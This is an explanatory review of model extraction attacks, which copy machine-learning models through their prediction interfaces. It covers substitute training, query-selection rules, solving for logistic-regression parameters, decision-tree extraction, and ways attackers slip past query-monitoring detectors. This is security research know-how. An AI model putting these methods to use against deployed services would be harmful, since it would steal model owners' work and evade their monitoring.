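# Model extraction attacks classified by mechanism

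## What model extraction is and how attacks are classified

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as the name of an object or a credit score. Many companies sell the use of their models but keep the models on their own servers, so a customer can send inputs and read answers without ever holding the model. A model extraction attack, which many authors call model stealing, copies such a model, or recovers facts about it, without the owner handing it over. The model that the attacker copies is the target model. The copy that the attacker trains or reconstructs is the substitute model. (Papers in the field also write "victim" or "oracle" for the first, and "surrogate", "clone" or "knockoff" for the second.)

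Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber surveyed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2023). They date the earliest attack to 2005, when Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of simple linear classifiers, and most of the literature to 2016 and after. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked the commercial prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. On Amazon's service, they copied a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the input's features into a probability, with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the target on every input they tested. Copying a decision tree on BigML took 1,150 queries and ten and a half minutes. At the time, BigML's lowest rate for 1,000 queries was between 10 cents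 and 5 dollars, depending on the customer's subscription.

### Extraction and the theft of the file

An intruder who breaks into a company's network and downloads a trained model's file has an exact copy of the model without having sent it a single query. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, an entry in the American non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists such exfiltration and model extraction as separate routes to unlimited use of a service without payment. In extraction, as MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes it, the attacker queries the model repeatedly, collects its answers, and trains a separate model offline with those answers as labels. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, makes the same distinction and calls taking the file direct theft. Network and disk security helps against direct theft but does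 little against extraction through queries, because that attacker uses the interface much as a paying customer does.

Researchers disagree on whether the term "model extraction" covers attacks that don't rely on queries. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack by query access to the target's predictions. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also includes an attack that recovers a network's weights from the power consumption of the chip running it. The wider usage seems more sensible, because an attacker with a probe on the chip never sees the model file and still has to infer the model from the power measurements.

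### What a neural network consists of

Many extraction attacks aim at neural networks, and four terms come up in nearly all of them.

A *layer* is one step in a network's calculation. It multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds an offset (a bias) to each result, and applies a fixed non-linear function. The most common is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

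A model's *parameters* are its weights and biases, the numbers set during training. A layer that maps the 784 pixels of a small image to 32 numbers has 784 × 32 weights and 32 biases, or 25,120 parameters. The largest image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues attacked had 193 million.

A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's answer is from the desired one, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss small. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which, when there is one right class, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that class. A model that gave the right class a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 on that input, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

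A *gradient* is a list of derivatives, most often of the loss with respect to each parameter. Each of these derivatives measures how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. "Gradient" can also mean the derivatives of the loss or the output with respect to the input, and several attacks depend on those.

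A model's description also includes its architecture and its training settings, or hyperparameters. The architecture is how the network is arranged, including the number, type and width of its layers and its non-linear function. The designer or an automatic search chooses the hyperparameters for the training run, such as the step size or the number of examples per batch.

### The interface and its answers

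In the standard setting, the attacker reaches the target through an interface. A query is one input sent to the target, which returns an answer. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read answers. Grey-box access adds partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture. An attacker with white-box access already has the architecture and the parameters, so little remains to steal except the training settings.

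The query budget is the number of queries that the attacker can afford or that the model's owner allows. Oliynyk and colleagues give the example of an attacker who needs 3,000 queries but has no money. If the interface allows 1,000 free queries a day, the attacker spends three days on data collection alone. Larger models generally take more queries to extract, so Oliynyk and colleagues also divide the budget by the number of parameters in the target model, which makes attacks on models of different sizes comparable.

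How much each query yields depends on the answer. Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox, and that computes raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for one photograph. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the three results, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Following the list in Jagielski and colleagues, from the poorest answer to the richest, an interface may return:

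- the hard label, which names only the predicted class: "cat"
- the label with its score: cat, 0.66
- the top few classes with their scores: cat 0.66, dog 0.24
- the probability vector, with the probability for every class
- the logits: 2.0, 1.0, 0.1

Logits contain slightly more information than probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 12.0, 11.0 and 10.1 produce the same probabilities as logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1.

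In 2016, the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned confidence values along with the label. The obvious countermeasure is to withhold those values. When Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks against it, they needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model, but their copies still matched the target on more than 99% of the input space. Returning probabilities for only the most likely classes may protect the model even less. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier with 1,000 classes, and one of their substitutes had the right class among its first five guesses on 85.0% of test images when trained on the five highest probabilities, compared with 84.8% when trained on all 1,000.

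### What the attacker wants to obtain

Jagielski and colleagues order the possible goals by how precise a copy each one demands. The loosest is task accuracy. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right, or, put exactly, the probability that the substitute's label for an input equals the true label when both come from the distribution of the task. Fidelity is the probability that the substitute's label equals the *target's* label, right or wrong, on inputs from some distribution that the attacker chooses. (Their definition leaves room for other kinds of agreement, such as closeness of the two probability vectors, though their own experiments use labels.)

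Suppose that an attacker tests a target and a substitute on 1,000 inputs and finds the following.

| Outcome | Inputs | Adds to the substitute's accuracy | Adds to its fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 860 | yes | yes |
| Only the target is right | 40 | no | no |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 70 | no | yes |
| Only the substitute is right | 20 | yes | no |
| Both are wrong, with different answers | 10 | no | no |

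Of 1,000 inputs, the target is right on 900, so its accuracy is 90.0%. The substitute is right on 880, so its accuracy is 88.0%, and it agrees with the target on 930, so its fidelity is 93.0%. The 20 inputs that only the substitute gets right raise its accuracy but lower its fidelity, so the two goals conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. The two accuracies alone don't determine the fidelity, which could be anywhere from 78.0% to 98.0%.

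Which of the two measures matters depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without paying to build one or paying for each query, so the thief compares the substitute's 88.0% accuracy with the target's 90.0% and would welcome a substitute that corrected the target's errors. Reconnaissance prepares a further attack on the target itself, so the 93.0% agreement matters more. A spammer looking for messages that a filter will miss needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the filter. Agreement also matters for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err, and for membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Adversarial examples also have a separate measure, transferability, which is the share of examples made against the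 substitute that also fool the target.

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier under conditions very favorable to the attacker, using the target's own training set and settings and varying only the random elements of training. The copies reached 93.4% fidelity on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. Tramèr and colleagues likewise report the disagreement between target and copy both on test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. They use the term "extraction accuracy" for fidelity in the sense above, which can mislead readers who compare figures across papers.

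A functionally equivalent substitute gives the same output as the target on every possible input. Its fidelity is 100% on any distribution, and the attacker can examine the copy's inner workings as if they were the target's, for example to see whether the network has learned personal attributes unrelated to its task. In the worst case, extracting such a copy takes too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks of width 3*k* require on the order of *p*^*k* queries, where *p* is the number of values an input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels (*p* = 256) and a width of 12, this is about 4.3 billion queries. Successful attacks therefore rely on assumptions about the target that exclude such networks.

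Exact extraction goes one step further and requires the same architecture and the same parameters. Queries alone cannot establish this for a ReLU network, because different parameters can compute the same function. Suppose a neuron (the unit that computes one of a layer's outputs) has input weights 2 and −1, a bias of 0.5 and an output weight of 3. Doubling the first three numbers and halving the last leaves the network's output unchanged, since ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles. Reordering the neurons of a layer also leaves the output unchanged. A claim to have recovered a ReLU network's parameters from queries therefore means recovery up to changes of this kind.

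Some attackers want only part of a model's description, such as its architecture or training settings. The architecture may be useful for another task, and an attacker often needs to know it before trying to recover the parameters. Training settings can be the result of a lot of costly trial and error. Oliynyk and colleagues classify both, along with learned parameters, as exact properties of a model, as distinct from its approximate behaviour. An attack on exact properties is more successful the more closely the recovered values match the true ones.

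Researchers judge extraction attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions in much the same way. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use such explanations, lists fidelity, task performance and the number of queries as the usual measures. It reports that fewer studies also compare the target's explanations with the substitute's.

### The five classes

Attacks can be sorted by goal or by mechanism. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by mechanism into five classes: query-based, data-driven, side-channel and gradient-based attacks, and a class for other data modalities (text, images and graphs).

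The scheme classifies attacks by the channel through which knowledge of a model can get out, in an order meant to run from explicit to implicit. Query-based attacks come first because the interface, which exists to give answers, is the most explicit channel. As owners restrict the interface, attackers turn to data-driven methods, which get more use out of the inputs they can find or generate. When both queries and data are scarce, attackers can still use side channels, which are physical or computational traces of the model's execution, such as its timing, power use or memory access. Gradient-based attacks come next, for models that expose their gradients or allow an attacker to estimate them from answers to nearby queries. The fifth class contains attacks fitted to one kind of data, on the ground that text, vision and graph models each have their own weaknesses.

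The table summarizes what Zhao and colleagues report for each class. In federated learning (fourth row), several parties train a common model by sharing only updates to it and keeping their data to themselves. A graph neural network (fifth row) makes predictions about a node using its features and those of the nodes linked to it.

| Class | What the attacker needs | Typical targets | Typical objective |
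|---|---|---|---|
| Query-based | Query access and a budget; for some methods also the architecture, or explanations of the answers | Logistic regression, support vector machines, ReLU networks, larger image and language models | A substitute with the same behaviour; parameters; architecture or training settings |
| Data-driven | Query access, plus inputs from the target's domain, inputs from another domain, or a generator of synthetic ones | Image classifiers, language models, graph neural networks | A substitute with the same behaviour |
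| Side-channel | Software access to the machine that runs the model, or physical access to or proximity to the device | Models on edge devices, hardware accelerators and shared machines | Architecture; in some cases parameters |
| Gradient-based | Gradients that participants share during training, or enough queries to estimate them | Models in federated learning; models behind an interface | Parameters or a substitute; training data |
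| Other data modalities | Usually query access, with methods fitted to the type of data | BERT and large language models; image classifiers and image generators; graph neural networks | A substitute with the same behaviour; training data; prompts; the links in a graph |

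## Training a substitute model on the target's answers

The most common query-based attack uses the target as a labelling service for training a substitute. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the loop in a form that fits most versions of the attack. (They later published the method as ActiveThief.) The attacker has a query budget and a pool of unlabelled inputs, for example 100,000 public photographs, and works as follows:

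1. Draw some inputs at random from the pool, send them to the target and record the answers. Keep part of them aside as a validation set for judging the substitute.
2. Train the substitute on the other answered inputs.
3. Run the substitute on everything left in the pool. This costs no queries, because the attacker owns the substitute.
4. Use the substitute's outputs to choose the next batch, and send that batch to the target.
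5. Add the new answers to the training data and return to step 2. When the budget runs out, train one last time and stop.

With a budget of 20,000 queries and ten rounds, Pal and colleagues use 4,000 queries for validation, 2,000 for the random start and 1,400 for each round. They retrain the substitute from the same random weights every time, so extra rounds take more computing time but no more queries. Splitting a budget of 10,000 queries into 20 rounds instead of 10 raised fidelity from 73.5% to 78.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or on German traffic signs.

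Developers also train one model on another's outputs to compress a large model into a smaller one, an ordinary technique called distillation. Attackers have applied it to language models too.

### Learning from probabilities and from labels

Suppose the target returns a probability vector *p* over *k* classes, and the substitute computes *q* for the same input. The usual loss is the cross-entropy of *p* and *q*, −(*p*₁ ln *q*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If the target returns only a hard label, the attacker treats that label as correct, and the loss becomes the negative logarithm of the probability the substitute gives that class.

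For example, a target might give a photograph the probabilities cat 0.66, dog 0.24 and fox 0.10. One substitute gives exactly these probabilities, and another swaps the values for dog and fox. With the hard label "cat", both have a cross-entropy loss of 0.42, so the loss doesn't distinguish them. With the full probability vector, the losses are 0.85 and 0.97, so training corrects the swap. Training on the hard label also moves the first substitute away from the target's probabilities, because the loss keeps falling as the probability for cat rises towards 1.

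A hard label gives no information about how the target ranks the losing classes. The derivative of the loss with respect to the substitute's logit for class *j* is *q*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ, where *q*ⱼ is the substitute's current probability for that class and *p*ⱼ is the target's. A hard label sets *p*ⱼ to 1 for the named class and 0 for the others, so for each of the others the derivative is just *q*ⱼ. Over ten classes, a hard label carries at most 3.3 bits, whereas a probability vector contains nine independent numbers.

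Pal and colleagues measured the difference on four image classifiers, each time using whichever selection rule worked best. The figures are fidelity on the target's test set.

| Target's task | 10,000 hard labels | 10,000 probability vectors | 30,000 hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.80% | 98.61% | 98.18% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.51% | 82.13% | 83.38% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64.20% | 77.29% | 78.36% |
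| Traffic signs | 72.71% | 86.90% | 86.71% |

In this experiment, 10,000 probability vectors were about as useful as 30,000 hard labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports that every earlier paper on copying image classifiers that compared the two kinds of answer also found probabilities better. Coarse answers increase the number of queries an attacker needs but don't stop the attack, as Tramèr and colleagues found with simpler models.

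### An early attack with labels alone

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, applied the query-and-train loop to neural networks, using hard labels and almost no data. They wanted to create adversarial examples, so matching the target's decision boundaries mattered more than the substitute's accuracy.

Their main target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on data they uploaded. It was 94.97% accurate. As a starting set, they used either 150 images from the MNIST test set or 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They had tried querying with random noise, but substitutes trained on it failed to learn.

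New queries came from small changes to old ones. For an input *x* that the target had labelled as class *c*, they computed

*x*′ = *x* + λ · sign(∂*F*_c/∂*x*),

where *F*_c is the substitute's output for class *c* and λ = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The step moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the output. The gradients are the substitute's own. The attacker has the substitute's parameters and can differentiate it exactly without sending a query, while the target returns nothing except labels. The attack therefore counts as query-based even though it relies on gradients throughout.

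Each round doubles the data, so 100 starting digits become 6,400 queries after six rounds. The substitutes' accuracy was low by ordinary standards, at 81.20% from the MNIST start and 67.00% from the drawn digits. But the target misclassified 84.24% and 78.72%, respectively, of the adversarial examples that Papernot and colleagues made with them at a pixel change of 0.3. On traffic signs, adversarial examples from a substitute with only 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.42%.

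The doubling soon requires many queries, so Papernot and colleagues extended only a random sample of 400 inputs in each later round, which cut the total for ten rounds from 102,400 queries to 3,600. They also flipped the sign of λ every few rounds, which raised the substitute's agreement with a neural network's labels from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suggest that flipping helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range. It may also help because a positive step makes the substitute more confident in the class the target named, while a negative step moves the input towards a boundary, where a new label is more informative.

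Adversarial examples made with 800 queries fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. The training loop did worse against a decision tree, whose output jumps abruptly between regions. The basic neural substitute matched 62.75% of the tree's labels, compared with 78% to 82% for the four other kinds of target model.

### Rules for choosing the next queries

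Zhao and colleagues define the selection problem as finding the set of at most *B* inputs whose answers give the most information about the target. The attacker can't compute that information before seeing the answers, so practical rules use a quantity the attacker can compute on the substitute. Pal and colleagues tested three such rules on a pool of 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

Under the *uncertainty* rule, the attacker queries the inputs for which the substitute's probabilities have the highest entropy, −Σ *q*ⱼ ln *q*ⱼ. For example, the attacker would choose an input with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which has an entropy of 1.10, over one with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which has an entropy of 0.11.

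For *diversity*, Pal and colleagues use a rule called K-center. It takes the substitute's probability vector for each candidate, measures the distance to the nearest vector among the inputs already chosen, and picks the candidate with the greatest distance. It then adds that candidate to the chosen inputs and repeats until the batch is full.

The *boundary* rule applies DeepFool, a method for making adversarial examples, to every candidate. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the substitute's label, and the attacker queries the target with the candidates that needed the least change. The attacker uses the altered images only to measure distance to the substitute's decision boundary and never sends them to the target.

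Inputs near the boundary can be near-duplicates, and diverse inputs can be uninformative, so Pal and colleagues also combined the two rules by shortlisting inputs near the boundary and then picking a diverse subset. Over 20 experiments (four image tasks, each with five query budgets from 10,000 to 30,000), the combination gave the highest fidelity 13 times, diversity alone five times and the boundary rule alone twice. Choosing inputs by uncertainty never gave the highest fidelity and did worse than random choice six times.

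The size of the gains matters more than the number of wins. At 30,000 queries, the combined rule beat random choice by 11.8 points on Fashion-MNIST but by only 0.8 on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on traffic signs. The results are also noisy. On Fashion-MNIST, the combined rule's fidelity fell from 83.24% to 80.83% when the number of queries rose from 20,000 to 25,000, a larger change than many of the differences between rules. The paper's headline figure, an average 4.7-fold improvement, compares the attack with one that queries with random noise, which reached 10.6% on CIFAR-10, about the level of guessing.

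Other attackers use a learning algorithm to choose which inputs to query, as Knockoff Nets does with reinforcement learning. In their 2025 experiments, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber tried active learning (selection by rules such as those above), adversarial changes to the inputs, and both together, against targets that returned only labels. At their largest budget, 45,000 queries, the attacker queries the entire pool, so active learning changes nothing. Selection helps only when the attacker has more inputs than queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports that active learning can also improve an attack whose inputs are all artificial images.

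### The size and starting point of the substitute

An attacker with black-box access must guess at an architecture for the substitute. Zhao and colleagues report that attackers usually choose one with at least the capacity they suspect the target has. Pal and colleagues tested this choice using networks with two, three and four convolution blocks (groups of layers suited to images) as both target and substitute. The table gives fidelity in percent for two of their four tasks.

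| Task | Target | Small substitute | Medium substitute | Large substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Small | 87.15 | 80.15 | 75.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Medium | 81.50 | 84.17 | 79.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Large | 79.83 | 73.35 | 84.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 78.34 | 76.83 | 74.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Medium | 80.66 | 81.57 | 81.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 74.34 | 79.17 | 78.82 |

The substitute with the target's own architecture did best in nine of twelve cases across the four tasks. A substitute that was too large lost up to 12 points. Pal and colleagues suspect that larger substitutes overfit the collected answers and that smaller ones lack the capacity to reproduce the target. The second explanation doesn't fit every result, because the medium substitute did worse than the small one against the large Fashion-MNIST target. Papernot and colleagues judged that architecture had little effect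 on their attack, but the share of adversarial examples that transferred ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across their nine substitutes. The range was narrower at larger pixel changes.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber argue that attackers should choose a substitute architecture that suits their data instead of trying to match the target's. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers, a SimpleNet with about 5 million parameters and two versions of ResNet-34, which has about 21 million. The attacker saw only labels. When they copied a ResNet-34 using its own training images, a smaller ResNet-18 substitute had higher fidelity than a ResNet-34 substitute at every query budget up to 20,000 (82.50% against 78.74% at 1,000 queries). The ResNet-34 substitute overtook it only at 45,000 queries, by 0.1 percentage points.

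Their experiments also varied the substitutes' starting weights. SimpleNet began with random weights, while both ResNet substitutes began with weights from training on ImageNet. A pre-trained network can already detect edges, textures and shapes, so the attacker needs queries only to train it for the task. With 1,000 queries to a SimpleNet target, a SimpleNet substitute reached 50.39% fidelity and a pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 81.31%. With 45,000 queries, the gap shrank to about one point, 90.61% against 91.71%. The two substitutes also differed in size, but SimpleNet reached 91.76% accuracy as a target, so it was large enough for the task, and the starting weights probably account for most of the gap at 1,000 queries.

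Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber advise attackers to train the substitute in the same way as the target, from scratch or from pre-trained weights. The evidence comes from the substitute trained from scratch, which after 45,000 artificial images reached 68.34% fidelity against a ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 51.01% against a pre-trained one. But the SimpleNet comparison shows that an attacker who has a pre-trained network should probably use it whatever the target.

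An attacker can also train the substitute before querying the target. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker trains it on a large set of generated images, then selects an equal number from each class and queries the target once with each selected image for a hard label.

A pre-trained substitute can be more accurate than its target. A pre-trained ResNet-34 reached 96.67% accuracy by copying a ResNet-34 that was trained from scratch and had an accuracy of 93.61%. The substitute's fidelity was 93.50%, because it matched 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its mistakes. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber conclude from results like these that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. This is a tendency rather than a strict bound, since a substitute can also reproduce errors. In one of their own runs, fidelity (91.95%) slightly exceeded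 the target's accuracy (91.76%). Failing to reproduce the target's mistakes matters if the attacker wants the substitute for reconnaissance, but not if the goal is theft.

### Why published results are hard to compare

Which version of the loop works best ought to be easy to look up by now. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour and studied the 47 that attack image classifiers. They sorted these by what the attacker knows:

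- the attacker's data: the same distribution as the target's training data, other data for the same task, unrelated data, or no real data
- the target's answers: labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients
- the architecture: the same for target and substitute, or different

This gives 24 combinations. A quarter of them had no papers, and more than half had at most three. The most common combination (unrelated data, labels only, different architectures) had at most 11. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues consider two attacks comparable only if they fall in the same combination, so few published results can be compared.

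Comparing attacks only under the same conditions seems a little strict. If an attack with less knowledge beats one with more on the same target, the result is still informative. But many papers omit the details needed for that comparison too. No measure of success appears in all 47 papers, and fidelity is often missing. The 12 papers that list their transferability settings use pixel changes from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger changes make higher scores easier to reach. Only 18 papers state whether the substitute was pre-trained and only seven do so for the target, although the starting weights can matter more than the attack method at small query budgets. Researchers also use "data-free" in two ways, with some ruling out real data at every stage and others allowing the attacker to train the query generator on it.

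To address these gaps, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues recommend that researchers state the attacker's data, the kind of answer the target gives, the architecture, any pre-training and the query budget, including validation queries. They ask researchers to compare a new attack with earlier ones that assume the same knowledge, report accuracy and fidelity along with the target's own accuracy, and leave the standard test set intact. They also ask for tests of each new component on its own, tests against defences and real services, and publication of code and negative results. Besides queries per parameter, they suggest counting queries per image in the target's training set. Data-free attacks with millions of queries use at least 100 per training image, while most others use one or fewer.

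### Small budgets and detection

Most experiments in the 47 papers used fewer than 50,000 queries, often between 10,000 and 50,000. Limits on deployed models may be much lower. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues cite a survey in which most deployed models couldn't be queried from outside, and some of the others allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, in some cases fewer than 100. Unlimited access was the second most frequent answer, however, so limits vary widely between targets.

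In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the pre-trained ResNet-18 was trained on 1,000 hard labels and reached 81% to 83% fidelity when the labeled images were the target's own training images, 69% to 73% when they were other photographs of the same ten classes, and 66% to 67% when they were artificial. The attacker may not notice the shortfall, because the substitutes trained on artificial images scored above 93% on the attacker's own validation set but about 66% on real test images.

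Attacks that generate all their inputs from scratch tend to need far more queries. The method in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) took about 2 million queries to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber reached 74% to 79% with 45,000 queries, partly because their substitute was pre-trained and their images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on real pictures.

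A model's owner can also look for suspicious queries and cut the attacker off. PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, examines the distances between pairs of inputs from the same customer. According to Pal and colleagues, these distances form a bell curve for natural inputs and a sharp peak for synthetic ones. The method of Papernot and colleagues can produce such a peak because each new digit image differs from its parent by 0.1 at every one of 784 pixels, so the two are exactly 2.8 apart (0.1 × √784) unless some pixels reach the end of their range. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues note that such monitoring can stop a suspicious customer after as few as 100 queries.

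Natural-looking queries are harder to detect. Pal and colleagues expect their attack to evade PRADA because it sends unaltered photographs, though they didn't test this. They concede that a monitor that estimates how much information a customer has gained might catch it. An attacker could avoid that monitor by choosing less informative inputs, but would lose some of the benefit of the selection rules. Papernot and colleagues point out that colluding users can split the queries between them. According to *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarking models against extraction, defences that alter answers usually assume that attackers' queries lie farther from the target's training data than ordinary customers' queries do, but the two groups are hard to tell apart in practice.

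These arguments are plausible because the detectors' assumption is weakest when the attacker has ordinary photographs of the right subject, which are easy to collect for image classifiers. The arguments don't measure how often a detector misses such an attack.

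## Solving for a model's parameters

For some kinds of model, an attacker can recover the target's parameters by treating them as unknowns and each of the target's answers as an equation in them, then solving once there are enough equations. The parameters of a substitute trained on the target's answers, by contrast, may not resemble the target's.

### Logistic regression

A logistic regression adds a bias to a weighted sum of the features to get *z*, then returns the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). An attacker can recover *z* from *p* by taking the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the attacker sends three queries to a model with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5.

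| Query | Answer | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknown parameters, so *d* + 1 queries are enough. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them as one batch.

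Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions for several two-class data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the targets' by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. A customer could therefore have a service train a model on a very large data set and then extract the model for the price of a few dozen predictions, which undermines any business that recovers its training costs through prediction fees. The extracted parameters can also help an attacker infer the regularisation setting used in training.

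If the service rounds its answers to two decimals, the three answers above become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the attacker gets weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. More queries reduce the error. The estimated weights are roughly in the ratio 2 to −1, so the attacker can query (100, 200), where the two contributions nearly cancel. The target again answers 0.62, which is possible only if *w*₁ is within about 0.0004 of −2*w*₂. The attacker then knows the ratio of the weights almost exactly, although their overall size remains a little uncertain.

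Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the returned probabilities on models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks using only labels. BigML was already rounding to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

Real services also process the input before passing it to the model. By default, Amazon's service replaced each number with an indicator of the range it fell into, with ranges set to hold equal shares of the training data. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of these ranges by changing one feature at a time until the probability jumped, and then solved for the weights as before. For a model with two features, this took 278 queries and cost 3 cents. The edges also reveal how the owner's private training data are distributed.

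### More classes and one hidden layer

With *c* classes, a logistic regression has weights and a bias for each class, and every probability depends on all of them through the softmax. The equations are no longer linear, so the attacker solves them numerically by minimising a loss, as in ordinary training. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so the search doesn't get stuck. Each query also gives *c* equations instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a five-class model with 530 parameters. A copy built from 265 queries matched it on 99.96% of test inputs, and one built from 530 queries matched perfectly.

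They also attacked a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 parameters. Its loss can have several minima, and the search may end in one that doesn't correspond to the target. Extra queries made up for this:

| Queries | Queries per parameter | Match on test data | Match on uniformly random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
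| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

This method resembles training a substitute on probability vectors. It differs mainly in that the attacker knows the target's architecture and the network is small enough for its answers to determine its behaviour.

When a model stores training examples among its parameters, solving for the parameters recovers those examples too. Kernel logistic regression is one such model, because it compares each new input with stored training points. Tramèr and colleagues built one on 20 images of handwritten digits and treated the images' pixels as additional unknowns, for a total of 1,490. With 50,000 equations, they recovered images that clearly resembled the stored ones. No commercial service offered this kind of model at the time.

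### Decision trees

Solving equations doesn't help extract a decision tree, because its output doesn't vary smoothly with the input. The tree sorts each input into one of a fixed number of leaves and gives every input in a leaf the same answer. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify the leaf.

Suppose an input has size 50 and colour red. The attacker keeps the colour fixed and tries sizes 0 and 100. If the answers differ, the tree splits on size somewhere in between, and the attacker repeatedly halves the range to find the thresholds, for example 40 and 60. After doing the same for every other feature, the attacker knows the exact conditions for reaching the input's leaf. The attacker then changes one condition at a time to get inputs that land in other leaves, and continues until no new leaf turns up.

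The method can miss a split if two leaves have the same label and confidence. On one public tree, with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, the copy matched the target on 92.45% of test inputs. BigML accepted queries with missing features and answered them from the point in the tree where it needed the missing value. This let Tramèr and colleagues start with an empty query and work down from the root. They got a perfect copy of the 193-leaf tree this way, and reduced the queries needed for a 318-leaf tree from 101,057 to 29,609.

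### Linear models that return only labels

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a spammer looking for the smallest change that will get a message past a filter. The filter returns only "spam" or "not spam". The paper's attack on linear classifiers with continuous features measures the distance to the decision boundary along each feature in turn.

The example from before will do, with a positive label whenever 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 is above zero. The attacker starts with one input of each class and changes the features of one, one at a time, into those of the other. At some point the label flips, and the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. Say that this is *x*₁. The attacker sets its weight to 1, which fixes the scale for the others, and continues:

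1. Keep *x*₂ at 0 and halve the interval for *x*₁ repeatedly until the boundary is found, at *x*₁ = −0.25. On the chosen scale, the bias is 0.25.
2. Increase *x*₁ by 1, to 0.75. The score there is exactly 1 on the chosen scale.
3. Increase *x*₂ until the label flips, at *x*₂ = 2. A change of 2 cancelled a score of 1, so the weight of *x*₂ is −0.5.

The result is (1, −0.5, 0.25), which is the true (2, −1, 0.5) divided by 2. An attacker cannot recover the factor of 2 from any number of labels, because doubling all the parameters leaves every label unchanged. Doubling them does change the probabilities, so the equation-solving attack recovers the scale too.

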